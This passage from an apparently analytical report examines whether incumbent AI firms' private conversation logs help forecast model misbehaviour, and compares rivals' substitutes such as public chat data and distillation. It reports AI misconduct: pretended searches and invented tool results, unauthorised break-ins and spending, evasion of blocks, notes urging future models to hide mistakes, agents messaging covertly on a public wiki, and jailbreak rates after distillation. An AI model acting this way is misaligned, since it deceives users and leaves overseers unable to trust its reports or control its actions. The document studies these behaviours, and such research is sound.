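If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the real model gives it one time in 100,000, each time the unsafe version gives that answer counts as 0.0001 of a failure. The average over all answers, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates the real model's rate. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Plain sampling would have only a 5% chance of finding even one such failure in 500 answers.

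The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has and most outsiders do not. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single requests to fairly small models without extended reasoning. They used an AI judge to recognise harm and warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that a judge would miss.

They also found that a harmless-looking change of wording can alter the risk enormously. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance when asked "What is the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances?" Millions of users supply an incumbent with many different wordings, but an entrant can easily generate variations on a known request using an AI model. The second wording came from Grok-3, which had rewritten the request 25 times. The entrant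 still lacks mainly the requests that nobody has thought of.

Several groups have developed the approach further in 2026. Liu and colleagues report that plain sampling needs about a million answers to measure a 1-in-100,000 event reliably. Their method takes less effort and doesn't require building an unsafe model. It generates many answers at once. At intervals, it pauses to copy the unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. It weights each answer so that the final estimate is still correct on average.

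Eshra and colleagues' method works even on models that a tester can reach only by sending requests. It splits a rare event into stages, so a 1-in-1,000 event might become three steps that each have a 1-in-10 chance. With as few as 200 requests, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce wastefully long answers. But their requests are artificial strings assembled from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often failures happen in real use.

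In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether artificially produced failures resemble a model's natural ones. They collected a billion answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and identified all those with certain simple features, such as profanity or a switch into Chinese. They then compared these answers with the output of various methods for producing the same behaviour. No method closely matched the natural examples while using little compute. Prompting the model to misbehave took few runs, but the results differed greatly from the natural examples and stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Training on natural examples worked better, but it took about a million runs to overtake prompting because the researchers first had to find the examples.

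An incumbent's production records already contain natural examples, which could save it much of this expense. How much is uncertain, because the test used very short answers and faults that a simple text search can detect. Xun and colleagues expect methods that do badly on these tasks to do badly on harder ones too.

### Extrapolating from a small sample

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test at all. They start from the fact that a request can carry some risk even if the model answers it safely. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows a certain bad behaviour, and convert it into a score:

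ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring at least ψ tends to fall linearly as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to shares too small for the test to measure.

Suppose the riskiest request in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the fitted line adds 0.5 to the score for each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 should have about a 1.5% chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 8%. A developer that saw no failures in testing could therefore expect the behaviour to appear after release.

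Jones and colleagues tried this on AI-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the risk among 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast for the riskiest request came that close 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

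In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues instead used their weighted estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, and accurately predicted the highest risk among new requests. But they used 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to predict the other 70%, a group little more than twice as large. Their result supports the better measure of risk but is weak evidence about long-range forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such forecasts, which suit the question of when rare failures might emerge at scale, from its own method, which estimates the probability of one specific event.

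A serious limitation of the forecasts is how far they must extrapolate. Jones and colleagues tested them over at most a factor of 1,000, and their suggestion that reaching billions of requests would take only slightly more extrapolation seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 test requests to one day of ChatGPT's messages is a factor of 2.5 million, and a small error in the slope of a line fitted to ten points grows the further the line is extended. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, but attackers change their tactics and people find new uses for more capable models. An incumbent can draw its test requests from recent use, while an entrant would have to approximate them with public or invented ones.

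Forecasting and weighted sampling both require the developer to name a behaviour in advance and be able to recognise it. An entrant that knows what to look for can use them to measure a failure that none of its users has encountered. But neither method would have led a developer to look for a model that used its browser as a calculator and pretended to have searched.

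## What private records add to knowledge of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI showed, after GPT-5.1's release, that the company could have found the pretended searches beforehand by having the new model answer messages from its users' old conversations. They also measured how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using public conversations instead of OpenAI's private ones. This is the most direct estimate so far of how much an incumbent's records help with alignment.

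### Replaying real conversations

The method starts with a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. For each one, the researchers keep the conversation up to and including that message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. A grading model checks each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts or falsely claiming to have finished a job. The share of answers that show each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way after release.

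A separate automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour not on the list. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using the 1.3 million conversations described earlier. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the forecasts would have been. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They replaced these on 20 April after making the replay more realistic, when people were already using the model but nobody on the team had looked at the results.

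OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts followed the real rates closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and a median error of a factor of 1.5. The method's best result was for lying about tools (misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result). The rate rose from 65 answers in 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198.

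OpenAI already tests new models before release on a set of real requests that have made its models misbehave. When the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, these hard requests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. The replay was right 92% of the time. Both methods use private records, so the improvement came from using an ordinary sample of conversations instead of the worst ones. A firm that stored only complaints and flagged chats would have nothing suitable to replay.

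Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly labelled almost all conventional tests.

### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. The geometric mean error, calculated from the published rates, was a factor of about 1.75 for the replay and 1.8 for the GPT-5.2 rates.

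The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so one poor forecast was enough to make the replay less accurate on average. The replay predicted that 127 answers in 100,000 would contain made-up facts, but the real figure was 322, much closer to GPT-5.2's 268. The replay did better when rates changed. It was more accurate than the previous rates for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that were more stable. A developer cannot know beforehand which kinds will change.

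This result is weak evidence against the value of private records, because the previous rates also come from those records. But it suggests that a simple count of past failures provides much of the information about the next model that can be got from the records. An entrant can make the same count for its own models.

The forecasts were furthest off for pretended searches, or calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They had predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, but the rate rose.

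To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations, which removed any difference in what users were asking. Most of the largest errors remained. The replay ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's and could not fully reproduce tools such as web search. If the replay had matched real use perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what the researchers suspect was the main mismatch. More users would not have helped, because the problem was in the engineering.

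Good information about calculator hacking was not enough to stop it from getting worse, which is as informative as the failure to predict the rise. OpenAI had it on its list before releasing GPT-5.4, with a name, a grading procedure and plenty of examples, yet the behaviour became three times as common from one model to the next. It may have been hard to train away, or OpenAI may have had more urgent faults to fix.

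The evidence that the replay can discover new kinds of misbehaviour comes from this one example. When GPT-5.1 answered messages that people had sent to GPT-5, it produced the pretended searches, and the audit would have noticed them. The old conversations did not need to contain the failure, because ordinary requests brought it out. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the models studied, so it was easier to detect than a rare one would be.

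It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT's traffic across these releases. An audit of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 found no others, but the audit's designers expected it to reliably catch only kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 answers. The method could not detect failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so the study cannot show how much an incumbent gains from seeing very rare failures, where its scale should matter most.

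### Public conversations in place of private ones

Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer to every conversation, and the researchers compared the resulting forecasts with the real rates in ChatGPT. The table's last column shows what each size of error would mean for a failure whose true rate is 100 in 100,000 answers.

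| Conversations replayed | Kinds of misbehaviour | Grader sees the model's reasoning | Average error (factor) | Forecast if too low or too high by that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent private records | All | Yes | 1.75 | 57 or 175 |
| WildChat | All | Yes | 2.44 | 41 or 244 |
| WildChat | Misalignment only | Yes | 2.5 | 40 or 250 |
| WildChat | Misalignment only | No | 3.1 | 32 or 310 |

The private records gave better forecasts, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for many purposes. The real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 in 100,000, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 2.44 can still usually tell a common failure from a rare one. Neither source is precise enough to detect a 20% improvement.

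WildChat is less useful for deciding whether a new model is better or worse than the last. Tests using it identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The nearest figure for private records is 74% (20 of 27 comparisons), but it covers only harmful content. Tests using OpenAI's hard requests were right in 16 of the same 27 comparisons, or 59%. Old public conversations may therefore be about as good for this purpose as the private test set OpenAI was already using in its launch decisions.

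Hiding the model's reasoning worsened the result from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also matters more to independent auditors than to entrants, because auditors usually cannot read a model's raw reasoning, while an entrant can read that of its own models. The fair comparison between an incumbent and an entrant with no users is therefore between 1.75 and 2.44.

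In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that access to the reasoning matters far more for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others. Without it, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, because an answer alone seldom shows whether the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use. A developer with that model and no users could have measured the habit by replaying WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, but it would first have needed to suspect it. Sheahan and Carroll used graders set up to detect this habit, and did not test whether an open-ended search of the WildChat answers would have discovered it.

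Private records seem unnecessary for a broad ranking of models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 requests from the public WildChat dataset, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. They then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models in both rankings, 53 were in the same order. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out that bias.

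### How large the advantage is

Going by these averages, an entrant without users would make forecasts about 1.4 times less accurate than the incumbent's. An entrant with some users may be at almost no disadvantage, because Williams and colleagues sampled only about 200,000 conversations with each of the earlier models. At ChatGPT's current volume, people send that many messages in about seven seconds. A firm with a ten-thousandth of the traffic would receive that many in less than a day, or somewhat longer if many of its users had opted out of training. The incumbent's billions of other messages add very little to forecasts of failures common enough to appear in such a sample.

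A small firm's conversations might be less useful for predicting its future ones, since its mix of users can change quickly as it grows. But they would be recent and with its own models, unlike those in WildChat.

The comparison may understate the value of private records. Much of the error in the private forecasts came from the imperfect replay, which presumably affected the WildChat forecasts too, and a shared error makes the two sources look more alike than they are. If OpenAI's repairs bring the private error close to 1, forecasts from public conversations may look much worse by comparison.

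WildChat was also a poor guide to misbehaviour that involves tools or longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll marked six such kinds, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few very large errors probably account for that figure, because the average error across all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, was only 3.6. WildChat's weakness here is still unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

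An outsider also cannot tell which forecasts based on public data to trust. Sheahan and Carroll could show that forecasts based on WildChat were fairly good only because they could compare them with the real rates. A developer with no users has to release its model to find out whether a forecast was wrong by a factor of 2 or 20.

The results with WildChat may also overstate how useful public data is, because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT and the study used it to predict ChatGPT's behaviour. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other developers' models. A firm whose assistant attracts different users, or mostly programmers, might get worse forecasts from it.

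OpenAI is the only firm that has published such a comparison, and it holds the records needed to check the figures. It might want to show that its private data is valuable, but it might also want regulators to believe that outsiders can audit its models without that data. Williams and colleagues did publish results that make their method look bad, including a correction that weakened their case. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 in 100,000 instead of 268, which made the previous rates seem less useful as a guide than they were.

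### How quickly this knowledge ages

Failure rates go out of date fast. GPT-5.2's rates came from conversations in December and January. When the researchers measured GPT-5.4 in the second half of March, 11 of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also varied while the model stayed the same, and for the median kind of misbehaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Part of it may come from OpenAI changing the standing instructions that its models receive. Users also bring different requests at different times of year.

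Requests stay useful for longer. Replaying messages sent to GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4 caused much smaller errors than the flaws in the replay did. The GPT-5.2 messages were about six weeks to three and a half months old. WildChat's messages were two to three years old and came from a different group of people, but the average error was still only 2.44.

Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage. They now suspect that using only the most recent conversations would have been better, though the evidence is hard to interpret because OpenAI made changes while each model was in use. If they are right, a modest but continuing supply of new conversations is more useful than a large archive.

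Old conversations usually lose value slowly, over years, but a change in what models can do may make them lose it suddenly. The firm whose users adopt the new feature first then has the most relevant records, even if a rival has far more conversations in total.

### What only a user's reaction can reveal

The replay discards everything after the chosen message, including the user's response to the answer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used that discarded part. Reasoning models searched millions of ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused it. They had no list of faults to look for. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

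One user asked ChatGPT for a small program to delete certain data from an Excel spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, without suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. A new model given the same request could write the same code, but a grader reading that code would have to guess what the user had wanted. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

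Public conversations are a poor substitute for private records. WildChat contains many annoyed replies, but people wrote them in response to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nobody knows how those people would have reacted to a newer model's answer. To find out how people react to its current model, a developer needs people to use it, but an entrant with a few hundred thousand users would have many such reactions.

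A change in a user's mood is also a limited clue, because users rarely get upset about faults they cannot see, such as the pretended searches. Sheahan reports that the judges still found some faults that users seemed unable to see, including one they found by luck. ChatGPT had polished a message asking someone to send a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges examined the conversation only because the pleas for money made the user sound distressed.

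The audit depended heavily on the quality of the judge. On a test set of good and bad answers, GPT-5 found more of the real faults than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than o1. Sheahan concludes that even o1, released about a year earlier, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. OpenAI's records therefore became more informative without any new users, because a better model could read them. An entrant that can buy or build an equally good judge gets the same improvement for its own records.

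Some of what the judges found was already public. Using only the text of conversations, they identified that people found GPT-5 less warm than GPT-4o and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. Sheahan points out that this matches comments on social media and OpenAI's release notes. The match is reassuring about the method, but a rival could have learned about GPT-5's colder tone from the complaints on social media.

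### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat because its behaviour depends on files, websites and other tools as they were at the time. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would be dangerous, because it might leak or destroy what the test is meant to protect. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to imitate the tools. When the agent ran a command or requested a web page, the second model made up a plausible result.

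To measure how realistic the simulation was, they showed another model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the model that imitated the tools a record of the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to the network. With all of these, the simulated runs passed as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

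When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past work in this way, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as it had originally. The replay also indicated that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most respects.

WildChat has nothing like these code histories and tool results, so private records probably give a larger advantage for agents than for chat, though Williams and colleagues did not compare public and private data for agents. But the 120,000 runs came from OpenAI's employees, so this advantage comes from having many staff who use agents all day and keeping good records of their work.

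### Where the cases disclosed in 2026 arose

Most of the serious misbehaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 also arose inside the firms. OpenAI published six cases in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and its list had grown to 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Those six occurred during training and evaluation, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Anthropic's cases came from tests and from its own use of Claude, as the title of its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) indicates. OpenAI also reports that long-running agents have misbehaved while it was using them internally.

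The table sorts the main examples by origin. It draws on the accounts above and on *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

| Where the misbehaviour arose | Examples disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training | GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling its future selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Other models passed each other answers through an internal software store, although their training runs were meant to be separate. |
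| Testing | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. |
| Training or testing | A model searched GitHub for exposed passwords to online services, then made up earnings figures. Another got round a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. |
| Testing or staff use | Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. |
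| Staff use | Long-running agents at OpenAI took actions that nobody had authorised. |
| Customer use | ChatGPT pretended to have run searches, wrote code that deleted a user's data, and promised work it could not do. |

Customers' conversations mostly revealed everyday dishonesty and carelessness, while the break-ins, stolen funds and efforts to hide evidence were found in the firms' own work. To find more such cases, a developer needs computing power to run many agents, people to design demanding tasks, and monitors to check what the agents did. A well-funded entrant could have all of these with few customers. The incumbent's users help it mainly by providing revenue to pay for these resources.

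These cases are a poor measure of where misbehaviour is most common. According to Kanchwala, OpenAI cautioned that its first six cases were examples and did not show how often its models misbehave. The firms chose what to disclose, and a failure from a test is easier to publish than one from a customer's private work. Unreleased models may also behave worse than the versions customers receive, and some of these models had access to the live internet during training or testing. OpenAI has since removed that access.

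*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of misbehaviour by agents, includes 24 incidents from public documents and classes most of them as having probably occurred during real use. However, 21 of the 24 come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with each new model. Because these reports appear on the day of release, the incidents in them are more likely to involve staff and early testers than ordinary customers.

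Having records of misbehaviour did not guarantee that a firm noticed it. The four cases OpenAI reported in October all dated from June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. In the hospital data case, the model had written down doubts about whether its actions were ethical, but the automated grader did not consistently flag them and marked some of its answers as correct. In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions to hide mistakes had appeared in about 2% of its internal summaries. A search of a few hundred of those summaries would very probably have found some.

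Outsiders sometimes noticed misbehaviour first. According to Fortune (2026), a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had regarded the activity as another instance of misalignment that it had already documented. The researchers did not need OpenAI's logs to find the messages because the agents had left them on a public site.

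## How rivals and outsiders catch up without the leader's records

A rival that cannot read the leader's records can still copy its products, buy or generate similar data, or hire people who have worked with the records. These methods have worked well enough for capability that the firm with the best model keeps changing. They work less consistently for alignment, because outsiders can see what a model does well more easily than what its developer has stopped it from doing.

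### Substitutes for users

Distillation is the most direct substitute. A developer sends many requests to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to write the same answers. In the classic version, the student also learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next fragment of text. Training reduces the sum, over all those fragments, of

P(teacher) × log(P(teacher) / P(student))

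which is zero only when the two models agree. A rival that reaches the teacher through a chatbot or an API usually gets only the text, so it trains on that.

A rival can distil an incumbent's model by training its own model on the incumbent model's answers, which already reflect what the incumbent learned from users. If a million ratings taught the incumbent's model to be brief, the rival's model learns to be brief without the rival collecting any ratings. The rival needs realistic requests to send, but it can get them from public collections such as WildChat. The main limit is timing, because a rival can distil a model only once it has access to it. If an incumbent kept its best model for its own staff, nobody outside could distil it.

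Rivals can also buy human judgements. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counts outside data labellers' pay among the costs of adapting a model, and puts those costs far below the cost of the initial training. If an expert charged $10 to compare two answers, the 300,000 comparisons in the largest reward-model experiment described earlier would cost $3 million. By comparison, the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023.

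Entrants can also buy text. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2026) describes a busy trade through licences, brokers and suppliers of synthetic data, and argues that having the right data for a task matters more than having a lot of it. But an incumbent that logs how its agent behaves while working for customers has little reason to sell those logs to a rival.

Synthetic data is material that a model or program generates for training. Korinek and Vipra describe it as a way to replace data with computing power, and cite an estimate that about 70% of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic. Abbott and Marar acknowledge that training on AI-written text can make a model worse, so somebody has to check the text. Checking is easier for code than for conversations.

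Staff know things that no dataset contains. According to Korinek and Vipra, new entrants often have to hire people from the market leaders and pay them extra to move. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three on Chatbot Arena. xAI began with no chatbot users, though it could draw on posts from X, Musk's social network.

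People also move to the large firms, partly because researchers want to work where there is plenty of computing power. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

### Which forces concentrate the market

If entrants can replace most of what users provide, something else must explain why so few firms lead. Korinek and Vipra give most weight to the cost of training. A model is expensive to create and cheap to run, so a firm gains by spreading the training cost over more customers and uses. Spending on computing for leading models had been roughly tripling every year. At that rate, $130 million in 2023 would become nearly $4 billion in 2026, and a market of a given size would have room for fewer developers each year. The market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether it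 will grow faster than the costs.

They also think inertia makes it much harder for a competitor to win users away. They rank feedback lower, writing that user data improves models but is "not the main source of quality gains". They don't measure this, but it fits the evidence from Cursor, whose later gains came mostly from larger-scale training and simulated tasks.

Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop that doesn't depend on users. A firm with better internal models can use them for programming and research, and so finish its next model sooner. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader could pull ahead permanently. An entrant could then fall behind even if it had all of ChatGPT's conversation logs.

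Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, gives data a much larger role. Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, argues that a firm's advantage comes from the combination of the data it already holds, its power to decide who else may use that data, and the new data its products keep generating. Economists miss this advantage, Radsch argues, because they examine one dataset or one market at a time. Google, for example, has more than 500 million users on each of 15 services, and has told other companies that training on YouTube's videos breaks its terms. X restricted access to its posts, which xAI uses for training.

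These cases are a good reply to Abbott and Marar, because a competitor may own the data an entrant wants to buy. But Radsch also reports that Reddit made $60 million deals with both OpenAI and Google, so some owners prefer to sell to everyone. The framework explains how the layers could reinforce one another, but it doesn't estimate how much they improve a model.

The International Center for Law and Economics draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Its paper *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024) notes that Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared. Yet in April 2023, ChatGPT had 206.7 million visitors, while Google's chatbot, Bard, had 19.5 million. On this view, a firm with enough data can compete without having the most, and its success then depends on engineering.

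That is strong evidence that data from search engines and social networks did not determine who would win in chatbots, but only weak evidence about deployment feedback, because neither Google nor Meta had a popular chatbot to learn from. Within months, OpenAI had the most relevant data. Google's later recovery is a better test. Gemini had more than a billion monthly users by August 2026, so OpenAI's early lead in conversations had not kept Google out of the market. But few entrants have Google's money, or an operating system and a search engine to promote a chatbot.

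Scholars on both sides cite Hagiu and Wright's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025). Radsch cites it on the debate over whether data advantages fade on their own when customers use several products or when extra data adds little. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the association of mostly rich countries, lists it among works on how feedback loops and other forces could compound a first mover's advantage. These uses are compatible because either outcome is possible in Hagiu and Wright's earlier model, depending on how customers learn and switch.

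### How often the lead changes

How often the leading firm changes is a rough test of these theories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. In its figures up to May 2026, the firm with the highest score changed four times in under four months.

| Date | Model that took the lead | Developer | Score | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
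| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 150.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 153.5 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 155.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 156.6 |

Three of the four gaps are about a point or less, and Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so some of these changes may be noise. The figures are better evidence that the two firms were nearly level than that they kept overtaking each other.

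Anthropic was close behind them. By June, its Claude Fable 5 had the top score on a different measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Even in October, Claude had only about a fifth of ChatGPT's web visits. A firm can evidently build the most capable model without the most consumer feedback. Anthropic may still have had plenty of the feedback that matters for programming, since many of its users are businesses and developers.

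Business use shifts quickly too. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied which models OpenRouter's customers use. A leading model usually kept first place for only a few months. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 existed ten months before then, and together they held just 20% of the market four months before then. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point that year.

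The OECD found similar pressure on price. It counted the developers whose models offered the best performance for some level of spending, and the number rose from two to eight in three years. A model typically kept that position for only a few months.

Customers switch models more readily than they switch firms. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly took usage from older Sonnets. In a given month, more than half of businesses used a single model, and most of those that used several gave one of them over 90% of their work.

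Consumers seem even slower to switch. Abbott and Marar report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which also uses OpenAI's models, together had 73.9% of the chatbot market in December 2025, down from 74.7% three months before. Gemini's share rose only from 13.4% to 14.6%, although Google's model passed OpenAI's by more than three points on Epoch's index that quarter. An incumbent can therefore lose its lead in capability for a while and still receive most of the feedback, which gives it time to recover.

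### How far behind open models are

Open models, which anyone can download, provide another test because their developers see little of how people use them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025, and four months behind on average from January to May 2026. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, which Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

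The delay is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch found that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. These tests differ from the general index, so they do not show that the overall gap is growing.

Such figures also describe only past progress. yaroslavvb measures the time since a closed model first reached the open model's current score. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a version of GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4-month figure could not show how long an open model would take to reach 60. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to be in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number hides which abilities they lack.

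A developer that sees little of its model's use can still come within months of the leaders on benchmarks, so user feedback cannot be essential for scoring well on them. It may still have helped indirectly, because an open developer that distils a leading model gets some of the benefit of that model's user feedback. Benchmarks also favour tasks with checkable answers, where users' reactions matter least.

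Buyers also seem to see something in closed models that benchmarks don't measure. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar intelligence, yet their share of OpenRouter's traffic stayed below 30%. Reliability, habit or better customer support could explain why buyers stay with closed models. A capability index also doesn't measure how an open model behaves, so a model four months behind the leaders in capability could be much closer to them in alignment, or much further away.

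### What a distilled model inherits

Most experiments so far suggest that alignment does not spread from teacher models to student models as fast as capability does, at least when nobody plans for it.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) used Meditron-7B, a medical model, to train Llama 3 8B, then tested both models on 50 harmful medical requests. Llama gave unsafe answers to 43 of them, up from 23 before the training. Meditron gave unsafe answers to 33.

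A smaller model can become less safe when trained on the responses of a safer one. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Only 3.1% of attempts to get round o1-mini's safeguards succeeded. The researchers trained smaller models on its responses to make them safer, but the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for one model and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, though the second increase could be chance.

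*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that student models trained on benign tasks became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. All three experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The effect might be larger or smaller if a large developer retrained a whole model.

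*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It compared ways of teaching a model to reason and found that distillation protected private information best. In the hardest privacy test, the distilled model leaked information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary model. But the distilled model refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary model refused 0.5%.

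Safety can pass to a student model when a developer designs the training for that purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model deliberately made to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests. A rival could do the same, but it would have to know which behaviour it wanted to pass on.

Many developers may not notice when a distilled model fails to inherit its teacher's safety traits. According to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), evaluations of distilled models check whether the student has kept the teacher's skills, but not whether it has kept the safety traits. Faults can also pass on unnoticed, as an earlier experiment found that a student could pick up a teacher's hidden traits from unrelated training data.

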